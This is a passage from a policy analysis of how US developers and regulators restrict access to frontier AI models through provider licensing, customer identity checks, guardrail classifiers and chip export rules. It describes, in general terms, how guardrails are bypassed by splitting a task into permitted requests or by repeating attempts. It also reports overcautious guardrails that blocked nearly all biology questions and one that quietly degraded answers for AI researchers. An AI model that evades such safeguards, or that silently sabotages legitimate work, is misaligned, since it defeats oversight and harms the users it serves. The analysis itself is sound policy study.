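Developers can restrict access without a law. Anthropic chooses which organizations may use Mythos 5, which amounts to a licensing system run by the provider. An organization gets permission for a stated purpose, and the provider can attach conditions and withdraw access if the organization breaks them.

A private system of this kind has advantages. The developer knows its model better than BIS does and can often see how customers use it. It can give the French bank the version with fewer safeguards so the bank can test its own software, and withhold it from the Singapore subsidiary without having to prove anything about the parent company. It can also start with a few customers and add more as it learns, whereas a regulation takes months to change.

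But the developer both decides who gets access and sells it. It may favor large customers, refuse a competitor, or approve a doubtful buyer because it needs the money. It doesn't have to publish its criteria or give reasons, and a rejected customer usually has nowhere to appeal. Small organizations are likely to do worst, since vetting a small hospital takes about as much work as vetting a large bank. The developer must also rely on each approved organization to control its own staff.

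In June the government took over part of this system. Lutnick's partial approval let listed organizations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. A Chinese engineer at a listed company in Boston could therefore use it, but a Chinese student at an unlisted university nearby could not. This makes sense if officials learn more from an employer's checks than from a passport. Anthropic kept consulting officials about new partners after the order ended.

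This informal arrangement is quick but hard to challenge. If Anthropic turned down the French bank after talking to officials, the bank might never learn who had made the decision, and it could not easily sue the government over what was formally a company's choice. A published licensing rule would be slower, but the bank would know which agency to ask and what evidence to bring.

At the G7 summit in France, Lutnick proposed extending the approach to allies by giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest frontier models, according to CEPA, a research institute focused on US-European relations. CEPA warns that allies would then compete for a place on a list that Washington could change at will. Published criteria and a notice period before removal would reduce that risk. Without them, the French bank could pass all of Anthropic's checks and still lose access because of a dispute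 between Paris and Washington.

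## How do providers check who their customers are, and what does it cost?

An American provider must know who its customers are to exclude Chinese companies or admit only trusted partners. Banks call the checks involved "know your customer", or KYC. Better checks could have spared most of Anthropic's American customers in June, but no single check reveals everything an access rule might depend on.

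### What each check can show

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company applies directly to an American AI provider for an account.

The provider might start by asking the employee who fills in the form for a government identity document and a selfie. If the faces match, the applicant is probably the person named on the document. But the document may not reveal the person's nationality. A passport shows one citizenship, though some people have two, and a driver's license usually shows none. The check also covers only one person, so a Singaporean manager can pass it honestly and then give the account's key to fifty engineers in Shanghai.

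Next, the provider can look up the subsidiary in Singapore's company register to confirm that it exists and where it is registered. Since anyone can copy a registration number, the provider also needs evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. The subsidiary would pass all these checks easily because it really is a Singapore company.

The provider therefore has to find out who owns the subsidiary, which is much harder. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 percent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 80 percent of the subsidiary. The Beijing company's share of the subsidiary is less than half (0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent), but it controls the subsidiary through the holding company. A rule that follows control up the chain would exclude the subsidiary, but one that only multiplies the percentages would not.

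Providers often can't get the facts they need for either calculation. Many company registers do not publish owners' names, and governments do not always collect them. In 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, finalized an earlier rule that narrowed the reporting of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. A provider may have to rely on what the customer says. If that turns out to be false, the provider at least has a reason to close the account.

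Location is easier to check but also easier to fake. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. An API user may not need one, because the provider sees the address of the server that sends the requests. If the subsidiary's server in Singapore forwards requests from Shanghai, they seem to come from Singapore. The engineers' working hours would not reveal their location either, because Singapore and China share a time zone.

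Addresses, phone numbers and payment cards reveal even less about nationality. A Chinese student in Boston may have an American address, phone number and bank card, while an American in Shanghai may have none of these. The details can still be useful if they contradict each other, or if forty supposedly unrelated accounts share one card.

The provider can also compare the customer's name with government lists, such as BIS's Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. A match is a reason to investigate, but the lack of one proves little because most Chinese companies are not on any list. Comparing names also leads to mistakes, because people can spell the same Chinese name in several ways in the Latin alphabet and many unrelated people share a spelling.

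Any of these answers can go out of date. A company may get a new owner, or an employee may sell a verified account. Providers can repeat the checks on a schedule or when something changes, such as the payment card, country or usage. Repeating them more often catches more changes, but it also bothers more customers who have done nothing unusual.

If the subsidiary buys through a reseller, none of these checks covers it. The provider must then either trust the reseller to check its own customers or insist on seeing their details. Resellers may resist sharing those details, since a provider that knows who their customers are could sell to those customers directly.

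### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

When OpenAI announced identity checks for organizations in April 2025, one ID could verify one organization every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. By August 2026, OpenAI had tightened the limit so that a person could verify only one account or organization, and repeated attempts could lead to a block, according to its *API Organization Verification*. This makes it harder for one person to supply verified accounts to others, including the fraudulent accounts that some companies use for distillation. A group that can recruit enough people with real documents can still get around the limit.

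OpenAI may ask for proof of identity, proof that a business is genuine, or both. Individuals need an original, physical ID from a supported country or territory, and sometimes a selfie. Accepted IDs include passports, driver's licenses, residence permits and employment authorization cards, so a customer can pass without proving citizenship. Businesses may have to provide official documents and a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may check against public records. OpenAI may also do "compliance or risk screening". It does not list ownership information among the things businesses should prepare, although the screening may cover owners.

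These checks control access to certain products and models, and customers who fail can keep using whatever they already had. OpenAI also restricts access by location. It checks the country when someone signs up or creates an API key (OpenAI, *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*), and it may block accounts used from anywhere not on its list of supported countries (OpenAI, *Supported Countries and Territories*). That list is a company policy and does not match the government's country groups. For example, it includes Afghanistan, which is in Country Group D:5.

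Existing users may occasionally have to prove their identity too. OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies, wherever they operate, if their ownership subjects them to control from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. This includes any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. A subsidiary that is 48 percent owned by such companies might escape the numerical test, but the broader wording about control would probably still exclude it.

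Anthropic extended its restrictions to Chinese-owned companies outside China, which it said had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, though Anthropic's terms already excluded users there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff wanted. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic checks ownership, and a subsidiary that was willing to hide its parent before could do so again.

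Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to collect citizenship data since June, but neither Anthropic's ownership rule nor OpenAI's verification page describes a routine check of every user's citizenship. If Commerce sent either company another order like the one in June, the company would probably have to collect citizenship data from a great many customers before it could safely keep serving any of them.

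### The rule Commerce proposed in 2024

The federal government has considered requiring cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks since January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, when he ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the foreign customers of American providers. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets from them, and moved to new servers before investigators could catch up. Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21. In October 2023, President Biden added two AI provisions, one about foreign customers who train large models and one about foreign resellers.

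Commerce combined these in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29. Every American company that rented out computing infrastructure would have needed a written program for identifying customers. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places where the customer would use the service
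- the means and source of payment
- an email address and phone number
- the network addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each use
- for a company, the names of its beneficial owners

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. Providers would also have checked these owners. They could have chosen their own methods, using documents or other evidence, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who each foreign customer was. Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

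Providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar programs, and to end the relationship within 30 days of having evidence that a reseller did not. They would have had to keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, certify to Commerce every year that their programs were up to date, and report foreign customers who trained large models with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

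Even in full force, the rule would not have prepared Anthropic for the June order. It covered services on which customers can run software of their choice. Customers who only send questions to a developer's model can't do that, so ordinary API access probably fell outside the rule. The 2024 proposal also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so the Chinese student in Boston would have been a domestic customer under it, but was a foreign national under Lutnick's letter.

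A month earlier, Heim and Egan had recommended that providers check only customers who used enough AI computing power to train a very large model, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Commerce's version was much broader, covering even free trials and services that only speed up websites. The broad version makes sense for catching hackers, who may need only one cheap server, but it is excessive if the main worry is a rival's next frontier model.

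### The official cost estimate

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because officials did not know how many companies the rule would cover.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running a program | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts each would check per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of checking one account | $39 | $39 |
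| Checking all new accounts, per year | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Keeping programs up to date, per year | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Total per year, including other costs | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

For the low estimate, officials counted 25 main providers and assumed that a fifth of them already had a suitable program. For the high estimate, they added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though they acknowledged that most probably did not resell cloud services. They assumed that each check would take a manager about 20 minutes, at $118 an hour including overhead.

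The number of accounts is the least convincing assumption. The low estimate assumes 20 companies with 100 new accounts each, or 2,000 checks a year. That seems far too few for the whole American cloud industry, which Commerce described as dominated by four large providers. If one of them opened a million foreign accounts a year, it would spend about $39 million on checks at Commerce's price. The high estimate includes more accounts but spreads them evenly over nearly two thousand companies, most of which probably don't belong in the calculation.

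Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. Large providers would surely automate much of the work, so the average check could cost far less than $39. But officials priced checks only for new accounts, although the proposal also called for information from existing customers. They also left out the foreign resellers' own costs, customers' time, and sales lost to providers in other countries. The estimate is useful for showing what kinds of work KYC involves, but not for predicting its total cost.

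Small providers would suffer most. Even in the low estimate, a company would spend about $6,600 a year updating and certifying its program. That adds $66 to each $39 check for a provider with 100 new foreign accounts, bringing the total to about $105 per account, but adds less than a cent per account for a provider with a million. Writing the program initially would cost another $9,440. Commerce tried to reduce this burden by letting American resellers adopt their supplier's program, but a small independent provider would have no such supplier.

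### Why industry objected, and what became of the rule

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the checks would rely on criminals telling the truth about themselves. Skilled attackers could get around them with prepaid cards, internet phone numbers and VPNs or, more effectively, by stealing the login details of a real American customer, who would have passed every check. The Chamber thought providers would do more good by spending the money on detecting abuse.

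This is a strong objection to KYC as a way to stop hackers, who need little computing power and only for a short time. It is weaker for a company that wants thousands of chips for months, because the American customer whose account was stolen would notice the bill. For finished models, it depends on the purpose. A spy with one question can borrow an account for an hour, but a Chinese company that builds its product on an American model needs reliable access every day.

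Under the proposal, Commerce could exempt providers from the identity checks if they ran an approved program to deter abuse. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, wanted this to become the main approach, and the Institute for Security and Technology was already studying how several providers might run such a program together. Abuse detection can catch customers who misuse a model after truthfully identifying themselves, which identity checks can't do. But it can't enforce a rule about ownership, because a Chinese-owned company that uses a model to write ordinary invoices does nothing that looks like abuse.

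Another complaint concerned the reports on AI training. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several trade groups signed, said that providers do not readily have information about how their customers train AI. Providers can see how many chips a customer rents, but not necessarily what the customer uses them for. The letter also asked Commerce to limit the reports to countries of concern. The Chamber proposed a similar limit for the identity checks, or at least an exemption for allies. Either change would spare the French bank most of the paperwork. But the provider would still need to establish that the customer was a French bank, since a dishonest customer could claim to be one.

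Commerce has not turned the proposal into a binding rule. In May 2026, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's 2023 order, which removed the basis for the AI training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order remains in force, and a March 2026 notice on GovInfo extended the national emergency on which it is based. Commerce could therefore still require cloud providers to identify foreign customers, but it would probably need other legal authority for the AI provisions. Meanwhile, BIS has made customer checks a condition of some chip licenses.

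### What happens when almost every customer is legitimate

Because restricted customers are rare, even an accurate automated check can flag far more legitimate accounts than restricted ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to customers it must exclude. A screen that catches 95 percent of restricted accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would catch 950 restricted accounts and wrongly flag about 100,000 legitimate ones.

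- Restricted accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Legitimate accounts flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990
- Share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ 100,940 = 0.94 percent

The screen finds nearly all the restricted accounts, missing 50, but fewer than one in a hundred of the accounts it flags is restricted. Real evaders would also soon learn which details trigger it.

If staff spent 20 minutes on each flag, the review would take about 33,600 hours, or a year's work for some 17 people. At Commerce's $39 per check, it would cost nearly $4 million, which a large developer can afford. The effect on the 99,990 legitimate customers who are flagged is harder to judge, because it depends on how the provider treats them during the review. If the provider only asks them for a document, most lose a few minutes. If it suspends them first, it may stop work at thousands of businesses. Even suspending them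 would do far less harm than the shutdown in June, which in this example would have cut off all 9,999,000 legitimate accounts.

The provider could make a larger share of its flags correct by screening fewer accounts. Suppose it checks only its 10,000 largest accounts, and 200 of them are restricted. The same screen would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 98, so about two-thirds of the flags would be correct. But the provider would not check the other 800 restricted accounts, which would be a bad choice if a few answers could do serious harm.

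### Delay, privacy and discrimination

Even a customer who passes may have to wait, which matters most to a company under attack. Voci's letter cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move beyond the first machine they broke into. A hospital that applies for a powerful security model after finding an intruder may be approved too late. Providers can reduce this problem by checking likely defenders in advance, although the hospital has to know to apply.

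A customer who fails a check by mistake may struggle to get it corrected. OpenAI says that staff cannot override a verification result and that it can't give further details about a decision, though some customers may be able to retry or appeal. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer whose verification failed after a document-reading error was told that the system did not support retries and that support staff could not reset it. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but even a small error rate would affect many people at a company of OpenAI's size. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required providers to have a way to correct such mistakes.

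KYC also leaves providers holding sensitive data that criminals could steal. A customer who wants a translation may have to hand over a passport, a photograph and a home address. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, noted that Commerce's proposal applied to individuals as well as businesses. Storing the data for the proposed two years would have helped investigators trace an attack, but providers would also have kept information about many customers who weren't suspected of anything.

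European privacy law makes checking customers harder. The Chamber warned that European regulators already distrust American cloud companies because the US government can demand data from them. Commerce believed that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but that may be too optimistic. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU law or a member state's law. A provider following an American rule would therefore need another justification, such as its own legitimate interests, and would have to show that it collected no more than it needed. It could collect less by having an outside verifier check the customer's passport and report only whether the customer may have access.

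A nationality rule discriminates by design, treating a Chinese dissident in Paris like an engineer in the Chinese army. Anthropic's argument that Beijing can put pressure on Chinese companies supports its ownership rule fairly well, because those companies have staff and property in China. The argument is weaker for a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad, though relatives in China may still be vulnerable. An OpenAI customer raised a similar issue in *Organization Verification Policy*, another thread on the company's forum, asking whether a Russian ID made someone ineligible regardless of where they lived.

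A screen can also treat people unequally by accident. Suppose that 500,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to people with Chinese names, and that these people receive 80,000 of the roughly 100,000 wrong flags because the screen uses names and travel patterns. Then 16 percent of the legitimate customers with Chinese names would face a check, compared with about 0.2 percent of everyone else. Many of those wrongly flagged would be American, Singaporean or Taiwanese. The overall error rate would still be 1 percent, so the provider would miss the problem unless it measured errors separately for different groups.

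### Is it fair to compare AI providers with banks?

Supporters of KYC often reply that banks have handled these problems for years. Mayer Brown (2024) described the customer programs in Commerce's proposal as similar to those of banks. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS defended the proposal by pointing to KYC duties in other industries. In June 2026 the government proposed extending customer identification rules to a newer kind of business, companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value (FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026)). The stablecoin proposal would treat these companies as financial institutions, according to KPMG (2026).

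So it is possible for an internet business to identify its customers. But the Chamber points out that banks work within international agreements and common standards for checking identity, while cloud providers have nothing similar and their foreign competitors generally do not verify customers. Someone who dislikes an American AI provider's questions may be able to switch to a foreign provider that asks only for an email address, whereas another bank would ask much the same questions as the first.

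A bank may also keep a customer for decades and earn far more than the $39 that Commerce allowed for a check, whereas many people open an AI account to try the service once, or spend a few dollars a month. Customers have less reason to give an AI provider their real names, too. Someone who opens a bank account in a false name risks losing the money in it, but an AI customer who does the same may lose only a small prepaid balance.

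Perhaps the most important difference is the purpose of the checks. An American bank must know who its customers are, but it can serve a Chinese student or a Chinese-owned company if no sanctions or other restrictions apply. A bank's KYC program is therefore not a model for excluding a whole nationality, let alone every foreigner, as the June order did.

The comparison with finance works best for large business customers, who expect paperwork, pay enough to cover the cost of a careful check, and need accounts that last. Heim and Egan modeled their scheme on finance and confined it to customers of this kind. They also borrowed the banking concept of "structuring", which means splitting one large transaction into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. To catch companies that split a training run in the same way, they suggested a cryptographic method that would let providers find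 out whether a customer close to the threshold is also a heavy user elsewhere, without sharing their full customer lists.

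## What do automated guardrails block, and what do they cost ordinary users?

Guardrails check what a customer asks and what the model answers, so a provider can use them without knowing who is typing. Fable 5 depends on them more than most models do, because without them it would be the same product as Mythos 5.

### How a classifier screens an answer

Suppose a programmer at the French bank asks Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, to write code that exploits a flaw in the bank's own payment software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes two stages of screening. The first is a probe, a very small program that checks all traffic. It scores how closely the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text resemble those from a conversation about hacking. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the two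 results together determine whether the system blocks it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a similar arrangement at Anthropic for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier reads the question and the answer together. It checks the answer in batches as the model generates it, so it can cut off an answer partway through. An older version judged questions and answers separately, and attackers could get past it with answers that looked innocent without the question.

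A classifier gives a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the conversation. No threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones perfectly, because some of them look alike. The French programmer's request might be word for word what a thief would write. Take an invented service that gets 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
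|---|---|---|
| High (0.9) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Medium (0.5) | 500 | 100,000 |
| Low (0.2) | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops another 1,500 harmful requests and blocks another 90,000 harmless ones, or 60 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it from medium to low stops only 400 more harmful requests and blocks another 900,000 harmless ones, or 2,250 for each. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

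### The safety margin

In a July post about Fable 5's guardrails, Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or breaking into a system to test it, are daily work for both security professionals and criminals. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws.

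The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories. Anthropic also sets them to block many requests in the third and some in the fourth, which it calls a "safety margin". A request must look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because it wanted to offer the model's other abilities widely, though it knew the larger margin would frustrate users.

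The margin also means that someone who fools the classifier slightly will usually get through only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June in this category. But outsiders may find it hard to judge how serious a bypass is. If a developer blocks requests it considers harmless, anyone who gets one through has still beaten the guardrail, and officials may reasonably ask what else will get through.

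Anthropic's June fix blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but that figure doesn't cover other attacks. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The fix also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many, so outsiders can't work out how much it disrupts ordinary users.

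When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had matched Fable's answers with this technique in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore blocked very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, unless the technique would eventually have unlocked something worse.

### How many requests guardrails block

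The first detailed figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, their system raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with 100 million requests a day, that rate would mean 380,000 extra refusals daily:

100,000,000 × 0.0038 = 380,000

The 0.38 percent rate is rather uncertain because it represents only 19 of 5,000 conversations. The system also needed 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone, and a provider has to absorb that cost or pass it on to customers.

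A year later, the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built did much better, flagging 0.05 percent of requests in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 100 million requests a day, the probe would send about 5.5 million to the classifier, and the system would refuse 50,000. Some of those refusals would be correct, so fewer than 50,000 would be false alarms.

The computing required fell even further, to about a fortieth of what a single classifier needed to read everything. Probes need little computing because they reuse calculations the model has already made. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe takes about 377,000 operations for each token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The full system used 3.5 percent as much computing as their version of the older design. If that design added roughly the 23.7 percent measured in 2025,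 the new one would add less than 1 percent, which is too little to be a serious objection to guardrails of this kind.

False alarms are still a serious objection, because a low rate on one topic does not stay low when the guardrail covers many. The 0.05 percent system covered only weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, distillation and most of biology and chemistry. At the launch in June, Anthropic said those classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests, but the broader coverage probably explains most of the gap.

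An average also hides differences between users, since a translator might never trigger the guardrail while a biologist might trigger it with every question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 passed about 8 percent of its tasks to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. According to the article, another testing firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The article also gives a refusal rate of about 35 percent on a test of long professional tasks. These tests contain more science than most people's daily use, so they are poor estimates of the average but useful evidence about scientists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered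 the guardrail.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay it for weeks or months while the classifier improved. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in testing. People asking about their lab results or studying for an exam should have noticed the difference, but Fable still passes requests from professional researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

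Some research is harder to screen because the same work can be both useful and dangerous. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier cannot distinguish a drug company's question about those components from a poisoner's.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's guardrails against hacking cause about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than Fable 5's previous guardrails did. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code for anyone, though it still may not write exploits. Three months after the June order, Anthropic was openly offering most of what the bypass had unlocked.

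The 85 and 60 percent figures are relative, so we can't tell from them how many harmless requests the guardrails still block. That number may not keep falling, because a developer has a reason to widen the safety margin again each time a new model is more dangerous. Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, and its guardrails still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

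### What happens to a blocked user

A customer whose request goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, which is much better than a refusal. Anthropic's own apps make the switch automatically. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves, according to an Anthropic help page that also covers the current model, Fable 5.2. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code along with the reason the model stopped. If the Toronto company's program checks only for the success code, it might send a client a contract with a clause missing.

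Users can work around a false alarm only if they know about it. One of Fable 5's guardrails at first made answers to requests about developing frontier language models less effective, without notifying the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, relays Wired's report that Anthropic apologized and promised to make this guardrail visible. A hidden guardrail gives attackers less information about how to avoid it, but an honest researcher may spend days looking for a mistake in an experiment that the guardrail weakened by design.

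Business customers also gave up some privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through cloud providers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. A bank or hospital that had arranged for Anthropic to store none of its data could no longer use Anthropic's best models on those terms. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud, and let eligible customers use Fable without storage until the system was ready.

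### Can a guardrail replace an export license?

A guardrail screens the content of an answer, but whether the answer needs an export license depends largely on who will receive it. In the earlier example, an engineer in Shanghai asked for code to control a plasma etcher. An American engineer at a chip factory in Ohio could ask the same question and lawfully receive the same answer. A guardrail that has only the text to go on must treat both requests the same way, whatever its threshold. If it blocks the answer, the engineer in Ohio is denied lawful help, and if it allows the answer, the developer may have made an illegal export to Shanghai.

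Just Security points out that export controls cover large parts of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other fields, so blocking every answer that might be controlled for some user would be safe but would make American models useless for much legitimate engineering and research.

A guardrail also cannot do everything a license can. Like abuse detection, it does not stop a Chinese-owned company from using a model for ordinary business.

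Guardrails are a good substitute for nationality rules when an answer is dangerous whoever receives it. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help with a nerve agent, and an American terrorist is as worrying as a foreign one. A guardrail applies to both, while a nationality rule would stop only the foreigner.

Most security work falls between these extremes. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful uses in its high-risk category differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It blocks such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. The block is therefore needed partly because Anthropic lacks information about the customer. Its verification programs for security professionals and life scientists supply some of that information, and verified customers get looser guardrails. This is closer to a license, because whether a request is blocked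 can depend on who sends it. It also brings back the work of checking customers. As of September, only American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, so the French programmer would still not have had access to it.

### Guardrails as a condition of open access

The best argument for requiring guardrails is that they disrupt less use than the June order, which ended all sessions. A guardrail that triggers in 5 percent of sessions leaves the other 95 percent unaffected. Foreign customers can keep using the model for ordinary work, and the developer does not need to check anyone's nationality.

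The government treated guardrails roughly this way when it lifted the June controls after Anthropic added the new classifier. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. No published rule requires such approval, but Fable 5 went back on sale only after receiving it.

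No filter is perfect, as Anthropic acknowledges. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the British government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. For Fable 5.1, a contractor called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known attacks. It never got a complete working exploit from the model alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits individually, so an attacker could make progress even if a classifier judged every request correctly.

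Repeated attempts can also get past a filter. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close an account after a few suspicious ones. But closing accounts works only if the attacker can't easily open another, so some identity checks help even a guardrail that ignores who the user is.

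Providers can also review conversations afterward, though that is too late to withhold an answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model that answered a customer then assesses whether the conversation was safe. On Fable 5, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94 percent of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. That error rate would be too high for a guardrail that blocks answers, since it could interrupt a million conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million. It is more tolerable in a review that interrupts nobody, provided that staff look at the urgent cases first.

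An imperfect filter may still be good enough. Licenses are imperfect too, since customers can lie about their owners and approved employees can pass answers on. Bypassing a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two bypass methods on a set of hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

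A government therefore needs to know how serious a particular gap is. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a bypass on the four measures that Anthropic proposed in June and add up the scores. If the bypass gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, assessors rate it CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy it is to use. They may raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

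The baseline moves as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have rated as severe, but the same bypass today would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Assessors would have to decide whether other American models count as existing tools, as with any rule that compares models.

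Just Security argues that regulators should not demand zero failures, but should be strict about the most sensitive technologies and more flexible about the rest. That seems right, but a workable standard would also have to count false alarms. A developer that faces criminal penalties for missing a harmful request, and none for blocking a harmless one, will keep lowering its threshold for blocking. The invented service could end up blocking a million harmless requests a day to stop a few hundred more harmful ones. Regulators could discourage this by requiring developers to publish the rates of misses and false alarms for each new model, measured by an outside tester on the same set of requests.

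## How are the rules enforced against cloud providers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates cloud providers mainly through their chips. It can attach conditions to a chip's export license and require a new license when a data center abroad starts using the chip for a different purpose. Federal law does not generally require cloud providers to check their customers' identities or put guardrails on the models they host.

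The rule of November 19, 2026, relies on both powers and adds § 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule already applies.

The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the official term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of the kind BIS already controlled, and the new name does not limit the rule to future superhuman systems.

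### What the November rule requires

Suppose a Japanese company is building a data center near Osaka with 5,000 advanced American chips and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Under § 744.24, whoever ships the chips to Osaka now needs a license, even though Japan is an ally, the subsidiary will never own a chip, and BIS has held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export.

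The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center, "wherever located", that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The rule depends on where the data center's customers or their parent companies are based, not on where the data center is, although Johnson describes it as covering data centers in countries under an arms embargo.

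Here too, awareness that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer that awareness when an exporter deliberately avoids learning the facts. If the Japanese company has announced the Singapore deal in a press release, the chip seller can't protect itself by not reading the release. But if the Japanese company hid the deal well, the seller had no knowledge and needed no license. This makes § 744.24 milder than controls that depend only on the item and its destination, under which a company can owe a civil penalty for an honest mistake.

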